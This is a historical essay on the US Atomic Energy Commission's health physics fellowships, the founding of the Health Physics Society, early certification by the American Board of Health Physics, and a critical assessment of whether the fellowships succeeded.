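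An approved list also helped spread the fellows around the country. Poor noted in 1963 that ten universities received 38% of federal research funds, and that federal fellows chose universities in roughly the same pattern. The health physics list included Harvard and Berkeley by the end, but also Kansas, Kentucky and Puerto Rico.

Between 1950 and 1970, 36 people served on the health physics board. According to the affiliations Pollard and colleagues give, 16 came from universities, 13 from AEC laboratories and production sites, four from government offices and three from private companies. Several taught at universities that received fellows. Stannard, for instance, taught at Rochester, which took part throughout, and served on the board from 1950 to 1953 and again from 1968 to 1970.

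The board members knew what a student could learn in a year and what a laboratory would expect of him afterwards. They also had an interest in sending fellows to their own departments, though the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made the final decision on which universities could join. Outside employers had much less influence. The AEC described the fellowships in 1953 as preparation for "radiation protection and hospital physics", but almost nobody on the board represented a hospital.

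Each university had an adviser for its fellows. The health physics advisers probably had duties similar to those in the AEC's fellowships for nuclear engineers, which ORINS also ran. Advisers in that program reported on fellows' progress, recommended whether to renew their awards, and made sure that they enrolled in the required courses and that any thesis was on a suitable subject.

### The summer

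After the academic year, the fellows spent three months getting practical experience in health physics at a laboratory. Their daily tasks presumably included routine surveys and record-keeping, though Pollard and colleagues do not describe them.

The laboratories were also working on problems that would have been hard to reproduce in a classroom. In 1950 Oak Ridge was starting an ecological survey of White Oak pond and the land that drained into it, and preparing a laboratory to test whether ordinary water treatment removed radioactive contamination. Its staff had developed a radiation detector about the size of a photographer's light meter. AEC staff were considering what might happen if a flash flood broke White Oak Dam, and whether to strengthen it. Their draft paper covered both the physical and psychological dangers of a break. A fellow who arrived from Vanderbilt the following summer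 would have been among people who worked on these problems, though he may not have worked on them himself.

Three months was short compared with the AEC's fellowships in industrial medicine, which let physicians spend a full year at an AEC site after a year of courses. Of the five physicians who had finished their courses by 1953, one was training at the Fernald plant near Cincinnati, and another was due to split the year between Brookhaven and Hanford. With only three months, a health physics fellow must have had a good deal left to learn in his first job.

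Each university originally had a partner laboratory, but this could not continue as more universities joined. ORINS kept using Oak Ridge and Brookhaven every summer and added two others each year from a group of seven, each of which had agreed to take fellows about every third year. The rotation gave their staff a break from teaching and let fellows train at places as different as Savannah River, which made plutonium and tritium for weapons, and the reactor testing station in Idaho. But professors probably found it harder to match their lectures to the summer's work when their students might go to any of four laboratories.

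By 1971–72, Morgan was the adviser for summer fellows at Oak Ridge. Ronald Kathren, who soon afterwards co-wrote the history of the Health Physics Society, had the same role at the Pacific Northwest Laboratory, next to Hanford.

### More universities and longer awards

In 1953 the AEC planned to select about 75 fellows for the coming year, nearly twice as many as in 1950. It added a third site, the University of Washington in Seattle, whose fellows would spend the summer at Hanford. The AEC limited each site to 25 fellows, so it needed the third site to reach 75. It said it was continuing the specialised programmes because the problems of health protection had outgrown the supply of trained people.

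In September 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission began giving universities money for radiation equipment and teaching aids, and two of the first 21 grants were for health physics. By late that year the University of Kansas had joined the fellowship program, and the Commission had tentatively agreed to let fellows choose the University of Puerto Rico or the University of Michigan's School of Public Health. All six universities were still taking part in 1971–72, when the program included 18 universities.

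The awards became longer too. In 1950 an extension was meant for selected fellows who wanted a master's degree. The AEC's medical advisers also recommended about 20 separate fellowships for doctoral training in biophysics. Later the health physics fellowships themselves could lead to a doctorate, with a second year the AEC called "intermediate" and a third it called "terminal". Fellows could spend these extra years only at universities that awarded doctorates and had suitable thesis research.

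Most of the doctoral research therefore probably took place on campus. Another AEC programme paid doctoral students to do their research at its laboratories, and some university scientists complained to Poor that this might separate graduate teaching from research. He replied that the laboratories had specialised equipment that many universities could not afford.

The three AEC programmes for training people to protect workers differed considerably in size and length. Each average below is the total fellowship years divided by the number of fellows, using totals from Pollard and colleagues.

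| | Health physics | Advanced health physics | Industrial hygiene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1948–73 | 1960–67 | 1952–63 |
| Intended for | New graduates | Working health physicists | Graduate students |
| Fellows | 910 | 30 | 80 |
| Average length in years | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

The health physics fellowships lasted 1.5 years on average, so no more than about half of the fellows can have had a full second year, and fewer if many stayed for a third. The programme supported some doctoral students, but it mostly produced people with a year or two of graduate study.

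### Fellowships for working health physicists

In 1960 the AEC created advanced fellowships for people who had worked as health physicists for at least two years, many of whom had never studied the subject formally. In November 1964, Physics Today's *Health physics* (1964) announced two AEC programmes for graduate study in the field, both run by ORINS.

The advanced fellows stayed much longer than the ordinary ones, for an average of 2.6 years. That is long enough for many of them to have worked towards a doctorate, which is plausible for people who already knew the practical work. They also cost more, at about $7,800 per fellowship year compared with $4,400 for an ordinary fellow. Pollard and colleagues do not explain the difference in cost, but experienced people probably needed more money to leave a salaried job.

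The AEC ended the advanced programme in 1967 because, according to Pollard and colleagues, it had met the needs of most people in this position. The programme had only 30 fellows, and most of the early health physicists had probably learned at work, so this claim is hard to take literally. It is more believable if it refers to the few who wanted several more years of university and could arrange to take them. The rest presumably relied on what they had learned on the job, or took short courses.

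### Industrial hygiene and the end of the programme

The AEC's similar scheme for industrial hygienists was much less successful. Reactors required unusual metals such as beryllium and zirconium, and the AEC wanted people who could control their toxic effects. Pollard and colleagues date this need to the mid-1950s, but the first fellows started in 1952, so the AEC must have recognised it earlier. A special committee reviewed existing university courses, and the AEC decided to support eight fellows a year for one year each.

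The fellowships began at Harvard and the University of Pittsburgh, and later extended to Michigan and Cincinnati. Seven people held them in the first year, four paid by Rochester and three by ORINS. The AEC's 1953 report mentions only four, perhaps because it left out the ORINS group. Until 1961, a fellow who needed more than a year to finish a master's degree could not extend the award.

At times ORINS could not find enough qualified applicants to fill even eight places. The AEC needed few hygienists, so it did not think a big recruitment campaign was worthwhile. Several more universities asked to join, but the industrial hygiene board resisted because it already had trouble finding fellows for the participating universities.

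The bigger problem may have been that universities already taught industrial hygiene as a specialty within their schools of public health. The AEC struggled to define a narrower specialty within that field. Meanwhile, the Public Health Service was setting up large traineeship programmes in all of these schools, and its trainees greatly outnumbered the AEC's. In health physics, by contrast, the AEC had helped to create the university courses and supplied many of the students.

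The AEC closed the industrial hygiene programme in 1963. It had supported 80 fellows over about 11 intakes, close to the planned total of 88, so empty places can't fully explain the closure. By then the AEC had more reason to cut programmes. In July 1962 it had moved its education work in the life sciences and physical sciences into a single division under Poor, who was then responsible for about 25 programmes. He told a conference in August 1963 that some would have to end.

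The health physics fellowships lasted another ten years. By 1972 the AEC had decided to end all its special fellowships, including those for nuclear engineers. The last full year was 1971–72, and the consortium, now called ORAU, closed the programme in 1973.

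## How did the trainees become a recognised profession?

Elda Anderson, who headed health physics training at Oak Ridge, wanted her students to have their own profession. She had come to the subject late. Born in Wisconsin in 1899, she headed the physics department of a women's college in Milwaukee and then worked at Los Alamos during the war. She produced the laboratory's first sample of uranium-235, according to *Let's Meet Physicist Dr. Elda Emma Anderson* (Mummah, 2018). She returned to the college in 1947 but left for Oak Ridge two years later.

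Many of her students remembered her asking wistfully where they would be and what they would be doing in ten years. Kathren and Tarr thought these questions led to the idea of a society. Kathren (1978), in *The Health Physics Society*, adds that she sometimes gave lonely newcomers a nip of good whiskey. These fond memories of a teacher who had died may give her too much credit, but her correspondence from 1954 shows that she also did a good deal of the organising.

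### Scattered graduates

Francis Bradley trained at Oak Ridge in 1949–50. He told Walchuk (2005), in *The Birth of the HPS*, that specialists from Argonne, Berkeley, Hanford, Los Alamos and Brookhaven had given seminars to his class. He then became the radiation safety officer at Ohio State University. There he had hardly anyone to discuss his work with. Artie Emmons at Michigan and Herman Cember at Pittsburgh, who had also trained at Oak Ridge, were in the same position. The AEC's sites had held their own health physics conferences, but these were little help to someone working alone at a university.

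Saul Harris, another of Anderson's former students, worked for the State of New York. In November 1952 the trade journal Nucleonics published his letter calling for a radiation protection society "for closer communication and solution of mutual problems". Harris saw a divide between people inside the AEC's programmes and outsiders such as safety engineers and state officials. He thought a society would benefit industry and government as well as its members.

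The editors of Nucleonics disagreed in a note under the letter. In 1953 H. F. Smyth, executive secretary of the American Industrial Hygiene Association, replied that radiation protection was "simply a new emphasized phase" of occupational health. His association had existed since 1939. Some health physicists apparently agreed with him, while others would have preferred to join the medical physicists.

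Smyth had a good case, because the two jobs differed mainly in the hazard. Hygienists also dealt with lead and solvents, which need their own instruments and chemistry. Harris made the more practical argument that health physicists had problems in common and nowhere to discuss them. Radiation was a small part of the hygienists' work, so they could not spend much time at their meetings on dose measurement or radioactive waste. But a radiation section within the association might have solved that problem.

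### Columbus, June 1955

Bradley wrote to Anderson in May 1954 to suggest a conference, and wrote again in September. In November she asked health physicists around the country for topics and speakers, on behalf of what she called a "self-appointed committee (membership unknown)". The AEC agreed to cooperate. Bradley's office paid for the programmes, and his wife, Bonnie, typed the proceedings. Delegates could rent a dormitory room for $2 a night. On the Sunday before the conference, Anderson, who was 55, was having dinner at the Bradleys' when somebody from the women's dormitory, which had a curfew, telephoned at ten o'clock to ask where she was.

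The conference ran from 13 to 15 June 1955 and was the first scientific meeting entirely about health physics. Three of its eight sessions were on measuring dose, and others covered waste disposal, air sampling and legislation.

On the first day the organisers handed out a leaflet listing ten possibilities. Health physicists could found a society, with or without a journal, or join one of four other organisations, including the industrial hygienists' association. Karl Morgan discussed the options that evening at a dinner for former AEC fellows. Lauriston Taylor, of the National Bureau of Standards, then asked who counted as a "qualified expert" on radiation. After dinner the group moved to another building, talked briefly and voted 180 to 15 to form a professional society with no journal, no paid officers and dues of $2 a year.

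Kathren and Tarr's account makes the vote sound more spontaneous than it was. Bradley recalled that the conference committee met Morgan just before the conference and decided to find out whether enough people wanted a society. Bradley then arranged a lecture hall for the purpose. E. C. Barnes, a safety director at the Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory who was influential among industrial hygienists, predicted good-naturedly that the organisers would railroad the society through. The organisers had indeed prepared for the vote, but the leaflet gave the alternatives, and only 15 people voted no. Barnes joined the society's first board.

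It is less clear who voted. The International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA) attributes the vote to the fellowship alumni. By then about 230 people had probably finished health physics fellowships, if the AEC filled its 75 planned places for 1953–54 and took 40 fellows in each of the two years before. For the alumni alone to cast 195 votes, more than four-fifths of them would have had to come to Columbus, so it seems likelier that many of the voters had never held a fellowship.

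### Staying independent

The next day the members elected Morgan president, Fred Cowan of Brookhaven vice-president and Anderson secretary-treasurer. Seven of the 13 people on the interim board worked at AEC laboratories.

The health physicists had not yet settled whether their new society should join an older one. William Ham, who chaired a committee on the question, called it the most controversial issue the society faced. Some members still resented what had happened when another group founded a research society a few years earlier. Ham's committee approached the industrial hygienists, the American Nuclear Society and several others, and most were willing. In June 1957 the committee nevertheless issued a 94-word report recommending independence.

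Kathren and Tarr attribute the preference for independence largely to status. Some scientists had snubbed early health physicists and regarded their work as semi-professional at best. That is an understandable reason to want a separate society, but it is not a reply to Smyth's point about the work itself.

The members also argued over the name. A committee considered 11 names and put two, "Society for Radiation Protection" and "Health Physics Society", to the first annual meeting, at Ann Arbor in June 1956. Somebody then proposed "Radiation Protection Society" from the floor. Bradley thought this split the vote and let "Health Physics Society" win. But Kathren and Tarr report that the winner had a true majority of the 198 people present; if so, a split would not have mattered. The vote made "health physics", a wartime term that had partly been a disguise, the profession's permanent name.

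The society had 628 members when it met at Ann Arbor. The proceedings mention 748 charter members, probably because that figure includes people who joined at the meeting or soon afterwards. Membership passed 1,000 by early 1958 and 2,000 less than five years later, and was nearly 3,000 by 1966.

The society's membership then fell to about 2,500. Many overseas members left for new societies in their own countries. The society also rigidly enforced its entry requirements of a degree and a year's experience. In 1970 it refused full membership to two applicants, one of them a certified health physicist, and their local chapter was furious. A survey after 1973 found that membership was also falling because several hundred people a year failed to renew. Sending them a second bill helped, and by 1978 the society had nearly 4,000 members.

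Members in the western states complained that people from Oak Ridge ran everything. In 1959 the society began recognising regional chapters, partly to give others more say, and by 1968 it had 30. The society still paid little attention to medicine. The Ann Arbor programme included a paper on veterinary health physics but none on medical health physics. Most members worked for AEC laboratories and had little interest in hospitals, and hospital physicists could take their papers elsewhere.

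### The journal

The voters in Columbus had rejected a journal, but two years later 89% of those who replied to a formal ballot wanted one. The society's directors approved it in October 1957, at a meeting in the AEC's New York offices. Morgan looked for an editor until Anderson and a colleague, John Auxier, persuaded him to take the job himself. The first issue of Health Physics appeared in June 1958, three months late, and included three proposed emblems for the society.

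Morgan, the journal's editor, and his two associate editors all worked at Oak Ridge. The directors worried about printing too many papers from one laboratory, so they appointed 50 advisers from 17 countries. The journal received 75 manuscripts in the year after its first issue, about twice that number five years later and about three times that number seven years later. In 1960 it gave a whole volume to the international protection commission's report on permissible doses from radioactive material inside the body, so even a health physicist working alone at a university had the figures at hand.

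### A federal job title

The US government at first sided with the hygienists. In the late 1950s the civil service classified health physicists as specialised industrial hygienists, which annoyed the society's members and increased their interest in certification. The civil service groups similar jobs into numbered series, each with its own title and entry requirements, so a graduate of the AEC's fellowships could take a federal job in health physics and be officially classed as an industrial hygienist.

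Health physics later received its own series, GS-1306, with the title "Health Physicist", probably between 1958 and 1967. The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) now defines the series. OPM's *Professional Work in the Physical Science Group, GS-1300* (1997) replaced an older standard for it, so the series predates 1997. OPM's *Physical Science Technician Series* (2001) reproduces a standard that the government issued in April 1967 and amended in 1980. That standard lists health physics among the physical sciences, which suggests that the series existed by 1967, although the 1980 amendment could have added the reference.

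The new job series put health physics alongside physics and chemistry, while industrial hygiene stayed in the medical and public health group. This gave health physicists the separate status they wanted, at least in federal employment, but a private company could still put a hygienist in charge of radiation.

### Choosing the first certified health physicists

Nothing stopped an unqualified person from offering advice on radiation. *Continuing Education Committee Activities and Other Stuff* (Willison, 2010) reprints a story in which the daughter of William McAdams, the first chairman of the certifying board, recalls him telling her about self-styled "experts" who had given people wrong information. A committee of the society proposed certifying radiation safety officers as early as December 1955. Anderson took charge of the plan the next year, and in November 1958 the society appointed her,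 McAdams, Taylor and two others as a temporary American Board of Health Physics.

Nobody yet held a certificate, so the American Board of Health Physics had to decide what made a health physicist competent. It reviewed the careers of 100 people it considered representative of competent health physicists and based its minimum requirements on those careers. It then offered all 100 people certification without an examination, and 80 accepted, according to Moeller's *History of the American Board of Health Physics* (1972).

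The method was circular because the board defined competence by studying people it already thought competent. It probably could not have avoided this entirely, since somebody has to set and mark the first examination, but it could have asked the 100 to take one written by others in the group. McAdams's daughter remembered him explaining that the founders took no test because nobody else was qualified to assess them.

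Many members objected to the plan, the method of selection or the speed, and some sent strong letters to Anderson. Jack Healy, who joined the board in 1959, had wondered how anyone could certify people in so broad a field. *From the ABHP Attic* (Bronson, 1998) prints Healy's recollection of Anderson's answer at a society meeting in Gatlinburg, Tennessee. She said the board would test the basics but would not certify knowledge of any particular specialty. It would try to judge whether a person would turn down a job he could not handle, learn new things and use good judgement. The board later made one exception, a separate certificate for power reactor work, which it introduced in 1978 and discontinued in 1993, according to the American Academy of Health Physics' *History of the AAHP and ABHP*.

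An open meeting in June 1959 broadly supported the plan, and the society formally established the board that October. Healy did not want the society to dominate the board, which sought legal independence in New York State. Officials there would not incorporate it until the state's education department had investigated. The board heard unofficially that the state had never before let a private group certify professionals. The board became a separate corporation on 1 December 1960.

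### The first examination

Fifteen candidates took a four-hour written examination in Boston on 28 June 1960. They scored an average of 58.7%, and the American Board of Health Physics certified 13 of them, according to Kathren and Tarr. The board's first annual report says that 11 passed. It also says the written paper needed a supplementary oral examination, so the board may have certified two more after further review.

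Most of the first certified health physicists qualified on their records rather than by examination. The board certified 196 people in 1960, before it had the results of a second examination held that December. At most 13 of the 196 can have qualified by examination, so at least 183 (93%) did not. Six senior figures, including Morgan, Herbert Parker, Gioacchino Failla and Taylor, who was then the board's vice-president, did not have to apply or pay a fee.

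The board assessed the other applicants more strictly. Its members reviewed each application individually, using a points system for education and experience, and contacted the applicant's supervisor and referees. They told at least 150 applicants that they would have to take an examination. But the American Board of Health Physics (1960) had decided that neither the certificates nor any publicity would distinguish people who had taken the examination from those who had not.

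McAdams still took the certificates seriously. He paid his 13-year-old daughter to stick gold seals on 172 of them, using a template he had cut with a razor blade. When she said that nobody would notice a crooked seal, he replied that each man had worked for his certificate and would "look at it pretty hard". He had also signed his own certificate, which amused her.

The original plan required everyone to sign a code of ethics before being certified. The American Board of Health Physics' *McAdams Awards Honorees* credits Healy with developing the code while he was chairman, which he became in 1961 when Anderson was dying of leukaemia. If that is right, the first 196 people certified must have signed an earlier version or none at all. Morgan, who served on the board from 1963 to 1967, thought it never did enough to make health physicists put people's safety before their employers' interests.

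### What a certificate was worth

By 1970 a candidate had to be at least 28, with a science degree and six years' professional experience. Up to two years of graduate study could count towards the six, so former fellows could be credited with a year or two but still needed at least four years of work. Most candidates took a written examination, with one part on fundamentals and a second on practical judgement. About 30% also had an oral examination.

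The board had certified 542 people by the end of 1970, roughly one for every five members of the society. Certification was voluntary, but several state health departments required it of the directors of their radiation programmes, and many states and large cities required it of people who carried out radiation surveys. Taylor had asked in 1955 what the phrase "qualified experts" meant, and two national standards bodies now gave certified health physicists as an example.

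Around 1970 the board was working with the Civil Service Commission on a long-term plan to require certification for senior federal health physics posts. Today, OPM's *Health Physics Series 1306* accepts a certificate as part of one way to meet the basic requirements, but a degree with enough science courses is sufficient without one.

The industrial hygienists were setting up their own certification at almost the same time. Their association appointed a committee on certification in 1956, according to the American Board of Industrial Hygiene's *Roster of the American Academy of Industrial Hygiene* (1962). In 1960 the health physics board expected to invite the hygienists to nominate a member. By 1971 the board had seats for nominees of the medical physicists and of the American Public Health Association, but the hygienists still had none.

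### Fellowships or laboratories?

Former Oak Ridge students took the first steps toward forming a society. Harris wrote the letter, Bradley proposed the conference, and Emmons and Cember were mainly responsible for the next two annual meetings. All four worked outside the AEC's laboratories at the time. Their training had introduced them to health physicists across the country, but their jobs then isolated them from those peers, so they had more reason to want a society than someone at Hanford with dozens of colleagues.

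But the fellows were never a majority of the members. On the same rough assumptions as before, about 300 people had finished fellowships by the Ann Arbor meeting, so they made up less than half of the 628 members even if all of them joined. All 910 people who ever held the fellowship would have been less than a third of the membership in 1966. Dade Moeller, who chaired the certifying board and later led the society, entered the field through the Public Health Service, according to the Health Physics Society's *The Birth of the HPS* (2006).

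Fellows were better represented among people who took the certification examination. More than 60% of candidates in the 1960s had spent at least a year in graduate school, and the AEC's health physics fellowships or a similar Public Health Service programme had funded almost 65% of them. The two programmes had therefore supported about two-fifths of all candidates, though the AEC's share was smaller. These figures exclude the older people who were certified without an examination.

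The AEC and its laboratories provided most of the leaders. Morgan, Anderson and the journal's first editors worked at the Oak Ridge laboratory, and 11 of the 13 people on the society's first permanent board came from the AEC or its contractors. McAdams had learned the work at Chicago and Hanford during and after the war. G. William Morgan, an AEC official, helped set up the fellowships and was a charter member of the society, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *G. William Morgan*.

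The two influences are hard to separate, because the laboratories also trained the fellows and hired many of them. A later president of the Health Physics Society told the society that he began with a year's AEC fellowship and then took his first professional job at a national laboratory, so his career could be an example of either influence.

Health physicists would probably have organised in some form without the fellowships. The industrial hygienists founded their association in 1939, 13 years before the AEC offered fellowships in their field, and the AEC's laboratories already employed enough health physicists to hold a conference. But the laboratory staff had colleagues nearby and their own conferences, so without the scattered graduates of Oak Ridge they might well have settled for a radiation section of the hygienists' association, as Smyth would have preferred.

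## Did the fellowships succeed?

Most former fellows stayed in health physics, and those who took the certification examination passed far more often than other candidates. The AEC clearly helped capable people enter the field, but it is much less clear how many would have entered it without the AEC's money, because nobody tracked similar people who had no fellowship. Nobody found out whether workers received lower doses where former fellows were in charge, either.

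### The cost

According to Pollard and colleagues, the AEC spent $6.078 million on its 910 health physics fellows, who held their awards for a total of 1,381 years. That is about $4,400 per fellowship year and $6,700 per fellow. The US Consumer Price Index for urban consumers rose about 10.6-fold between 1960 and 2024. If 1960 was a typical year for the programme, it cost about $47,000 per fellowship year, $71,000 per fellow and $64 million in total in 2024 dollars. These conversions are rough, because the multiplier would be about 13 for money spent in 1948 and 7 for money spent in 1973.

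The total probably leaves out some costs. The training building at Rochester alone cost the equivalent of 18% of what the AEC spent on the fellows, and laboratory staff gave up time to supervise them each summer.

A year's fellowship in health physics cost slightly more than one of the AEC's general science fellowships ($4,100) and less than one in nuclear engineering ($5,300). Pollard and colleagues call the AEC's spending on all its fellowships modest by almost any educational standard. That is fair, but even a cheap programme is poor value if its fellows would have entered the field anyway.

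### Who stayed in the field

The Oak Ridge consortium surveyed its former health physics fellows in 1954, 1956, 1962, 1964 and 1966, and then every year until 1971. It consistently found that 70 to 80% of them were working in health physics or still studying. In the last survey, 823 of 882 people (93%) replied.

| Occupation in 1971 | Replies | In health physics | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 260 | 242 | 93% |
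| University teaching | 162 | 145 | 90% |
| Industry | 150 | 116 | 77% |
| Military | 30 | 16 | 53% |
| AEC | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Other | 53 | 17 | 32% |
| All with jobs | 661 | 541 | 82% |
| Further study | 162 | 136 | 84% |
| Total | 823 | 677 | 82% |

The 59 people who did not reply make little difference to the overall share who stayed in health physics. It would fall from 82% to 77% if they had all left the field and rise to 83% if they had all stayed.

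The students matter more, because almost a fifth of those who replied were still studying and the consortium counted most of them as being in health physics, although some would presumably take jobs elsewhere. Only 541 people, or 66% of those who replied, had a job in the field. That is still more than the country's total of about 375 health physicists in 1949, and it equals roughly a fifth of the Health Physics Society's membership around 1970.

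The consortium was checking its own programme. Pollard and colleagues do not explain how it decided who was "in health physics", so it is unclear whether a professor who taught radiation biology would have counted. The table also combines people who had finished 20 years earlier with people who had just left university, so it can't show how long fellows typically stayed.

The survey lists only six people as AEC employees, although the AEC set up the programme partly to staff its own sites. The number is probably low because contractors ran those sites, but Pollard and colleagues do not explain how the contractors' staff were classified.

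Many fellows probably worked at AEC sites. Moeller found that 20% of applicants for certification worked at four large AEC installations, such as Hanford and Savannah River, and another 8% at AEC national laboratories. If the same 28% applied to fellows with jobs, that would be about 185 people. No single row of the table seems large enough to include that many as well as its ordinary members, so the consortium probably split them between government, industry and perhaps the universities, depending on who ran each site. The survey therefore can't show how many fellows the AEC's own programme gained.

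### Other fellowships

Pollard and colleagues write that few educational programmes could claim such high retention, but the AEC's fellowships in nuclear science and engineering could. The same consortium surveyed those fellows and the industrial hygienists in 1971, and ORAU (2006) later reviewed the results.

| Fellowship | Asked | Replied | Still in the field | If all who did not reply had left |
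|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health physics | 882 | 823 | 82% | 77% |
| Nuclear science and engineering | 1,330 | 1,272 | 83% | 79% |
| Industrial hygiene | 80 | 77 | 68% | 65% |

The similar figures for health physicists and nuclear engineers suggest that high retention had little to do with how either group was taught. Both programmes attracted people willing to specialise early and sent them into an industry that was still growing. The figure for hygienists is not really comparable because it counts only those in "nuclear fields", so a hygienist controlling lead dust in a battery factory would presumably count as having left.

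The AEC's general fellowships were not meant to fill one occupation, so they have no equivalent retention rate. In 1953 the consortium tried to find out what 863 of those fellows did when their awards ended, and succeeded for 757. Of these, 39% worked at universities or colleges, 26% continued studying, 19% joined private industry and 11%, or 84 people, went to the AEC. The AEC's own offices had few jobs for research scientists, so the 84 probably included staff at its contractors' laboratories. If so, the consortium had changed its categories by 1971.

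### The 1972 letter

In 1972, ORAU wrote to former fellows in every field to ask what the programme had done for them, for a final report on the AEC's special fellowships. It received 683 replies. Pollard and colleagues report that "504 or 85 percent" were still working in the field of their fellowship.

These numbers are inconsistent, since 504 is 74% of 683, not 85%. It is 85% of 593, so perhaps 90 people did not report their job, or perhaps one of the numbers is a misprint. ORAU's 2006 review repeats the numbers without comment.

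The replies would be weak evidence even if the arithmetic were correct. The AEC had supported 2,400 special fellows, including the nuclear engineers, so only about 28% of them can have answered, compared with 93% of the health physicists in the previous year's survey. People whose careers went well are also more likely to answer a letter asking what the programme did for them.

The letters are more useful as evidence of why people stayed. Pollard and colleagues concluded from them that a fellow's first job seemed to determine the rest of his career. Some who had left their field said they would probably have stayed if they had received an attractive offer when they graduated. If they were right, retention depended heavily on how many employers were hiring when a fellow graduated, which the universities could do little about.

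### The certification study

The strongest evidence that the fellowships succeeded comes from the American Board of Health Physics. In 1969 its chairman, Moeller, began analysing the records of everyone who had taken the board's full written examination. His background was in the Public Health Service, so he had no obvious reason to favour the AEC's fellows. Harvard's School of Public Health paid $500 for computer services, according to minutes of the American Board of Health Physics (1969). The AEC division responsible for the fellowships also helped fund the study. Moeller published it as *Analysis of the Records of American Board of Health Physics Applicants*.

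According to the American Board of Health Physics' *Annual Report of the Chairman* (1969), he started with 411 people and counted each once, however often they had taken the examination. His pass rates therefore show how many people had been certified by then, not how many passed on their first attempt. The two figures may differ greatly. Of the 67 people who took the full examination in June 1968, the board certified only 22 on their written papers, turned down 28 and asked the other 17 to take an oral examination. Since almost two-thirds of all candidates eventually got a certificate, many of them probably needed more than one attempt.

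By 1970 the board had reached decisions on 433 people. Pollard and colleagues quote Moeller's results for all candidates and for two groups with graduate training. Subtracting those groups from the total gives a rough figure for everyone else.

| Candidate's graduate study | Candidates | Certified | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the AEC | 132 | 112 | 85% |
| At least a year, supported from other sources | 149 | 78 | 52% |
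| Less than a year (by subtraction) | 152 | about 86 | about 57% |
| All | 433 | about 276 | 64% |

Pollard and colleagues report 51.7% for the second group, but 78 of 149 is 52.3%, so one of the two counts may be slightly wrong. The 149 may also include people who were still waiting for a decision. At most 16 could have been, and removing them all would raise the group's rate to 59%, far below the AEC group's 85%.

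Candidates with more education generally did better. Moeller found that the board had certified 52% of candidates with only a bachelor's degree, 76% of those with a master's and 80% of those with a doctorate. The AEC group did better than even the candidates with doctorates, so education level can't fully explain the group's results.

Candidates with other graduate training did little or no better on the examination than those who had hardly been to graduate school. One explanation is that many of them had studied other subjects. The examination covered 20 topics, including shielding, air sampling, waste disposal and the measurement of radioactive material in the body, and a student could get a good master's degree in physics without studying most of them. The AEC's fellows took courses designed for radiation safety work and then spent a summer watching people do it.

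### Better teaching or better students?

The AEC also chose its fellows carefully, which could have produced the same gap even if the teaching had no effect. Poor said in 1963 of both the AEC's and the National Science Foundation's fellowships that "the cream of the crop is skimmed off". The runners-up were in demand as research and teaching assistants, so they could pay for graduate school without a fellowship. The second row of Moeller's figures may therefore include some people the AEC had turned down for health physics. If so, he was partly comparing the applicants the AEC had judged best with those it had judged weaker.

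The 1950 intake, with about 190 applicants for 40 fellowships, shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that the training made no difference to the examination, and that 112 of the applicants were able enough to pass it wherever they studied. If the committee had chosen fellows at random, about 59% of both the fellows and the other applicants would have passed. But if the committee was good at spotting ability and chose 34 of the able applicants and six of the others, 85% of the fellows would have passed. So would 78 of the remaining 150 applicants, or 52%, and these two rates match Moeller's.

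To get this result, the committee would have had to choose able applicants about four times as often as weaker ones. That would be hard to do from application forms, but it is possible, because the committee was looking for people who would do well in graduate courses, and such people also tend to do well in written examinations. In 1961 the consortium tested its nuclear engineering board's judgment by comparing fellows' marks in graduate school with the ratings the board had given them as applicants, but Pollard and colleagues do not report the result.

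Fellows also chose whether to take the examination. Only 134 people with AEC support had taken it, equal to about 15% of the former fellows in the 1971 survey. Many of the rest were too young or had left the field, and some of the older ones may have received certificates without an examination. Others could have applied but did not, perhaps because they doubted they would pass. This self-selection would matter less if the other groups had held back to the same extent, but Moeller's figures can't show whether they did.

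The fellows may also have had an advantage because some of the same people had shaped both their courses and the examination. Of the 36 members of the health physics fellowship board, nine also served on the certifying board or its panel of examiners. They included Elda Anderson, Karl Morgan and Frank Hoecker, who was the fellows' adviser at the University of Kansas in 1971–72 and an examiner from 1963 to 1965. This overlap was not improper in such a small profession, and the examiners gave every applicant a guide containing old questions. But the fellows had learned from people who shared the examiners' idea of what a health physicist should know. Somebody who had learned the subject in a uranium mill might have been just as good at the job but done worse on the examination.

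The gap is too wide to put down to chance. Selection probably accounts for much of it and could account for all of it, but it is hard to believe that a year spent studying radiation did nothing for people's results in an examination on the subject. How much the fellowships improved those results is unknown.

### The Public Health Service and hospitals

The Public Health Service had the most similar programme, so its trainees would have been a fairer comparison group for the AEC's fellows than everyone else. Testimony in the 1962 congressional hearings *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout* said that the service's support had given the training of radiation health specialists "a great impetus". *Health physics workforce in the United States*, a more recent study of the profession, singles out the service as a heavy user of postgraduate training from the 1950s to the 1970s.

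Moeller's figures allow only a rough estimate of how many of the service's trainees tried for a certificate. The two agencies had supported almost 65% of the graduate-trained candidates, or about 184 people. The AEC had supported 134 of them, so the service must have supported roughly 50. That may be few for a large programme, but many people who trained in the 1960s would not yet have had enough experience to apply. Moeller counted the service's trainees among the 149 candidates with support from other sources and did not give them a separate pass rate in the results that Pollard and colleagues quote. If they had done about as well as the AEC's trainees, this would suggest that specialised training mattered more than the AEC's choice of students.

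Moeller's study also suggests that the profession was weak in medicine, although the fellowships also covered hospital physics. Only 2% of applicants for certification worked in hospitals. X-ray safety ranked seventeenth of the 20 topics by average mark, and candidates tended to avoid those questions when they had a choice. These results cover all candidates, not just fellows, and a hospital physicist could seek a certificate from the American Board of Radiology instead. Moeller thought that health physics courses needed to cover medical and dental X-rays more fully.

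### What the AEC did not measure

The best comparison group would have been the applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship, such as the alternates of 1950. If the consortium had written to them and to the fellows ten years later, it could have learned how many of the alternates became health physicists anyway. Neither Pollard and colleagues nor ORAU's 2006 review mentions such a follow-up.

For some later programmes, ORAU did compare participants with scientists in general. In a 1985 study, more than a quarter of the Department of Energy's graduate fellows worked in federal laboratories, compared with 2.4% of all employed scientists and engineers with doctorates. But this comparison has the same weakness as Moeller's. ORAU notes that many people had joined its research programmes because they were already interested in research.

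The fellows' replies to the 1972 letter come closest to an answer. Most of those who answered said they could not have pursued a graduate degree without the fellowship. Several said they had not known what health physics was and would never have made a career of it otherwise. The second group is more convincing, because many health physicists had entered the profession without a graduate degree. A physicist who could not afford another year at university might still have taken a job at Hanford and learned the work there.

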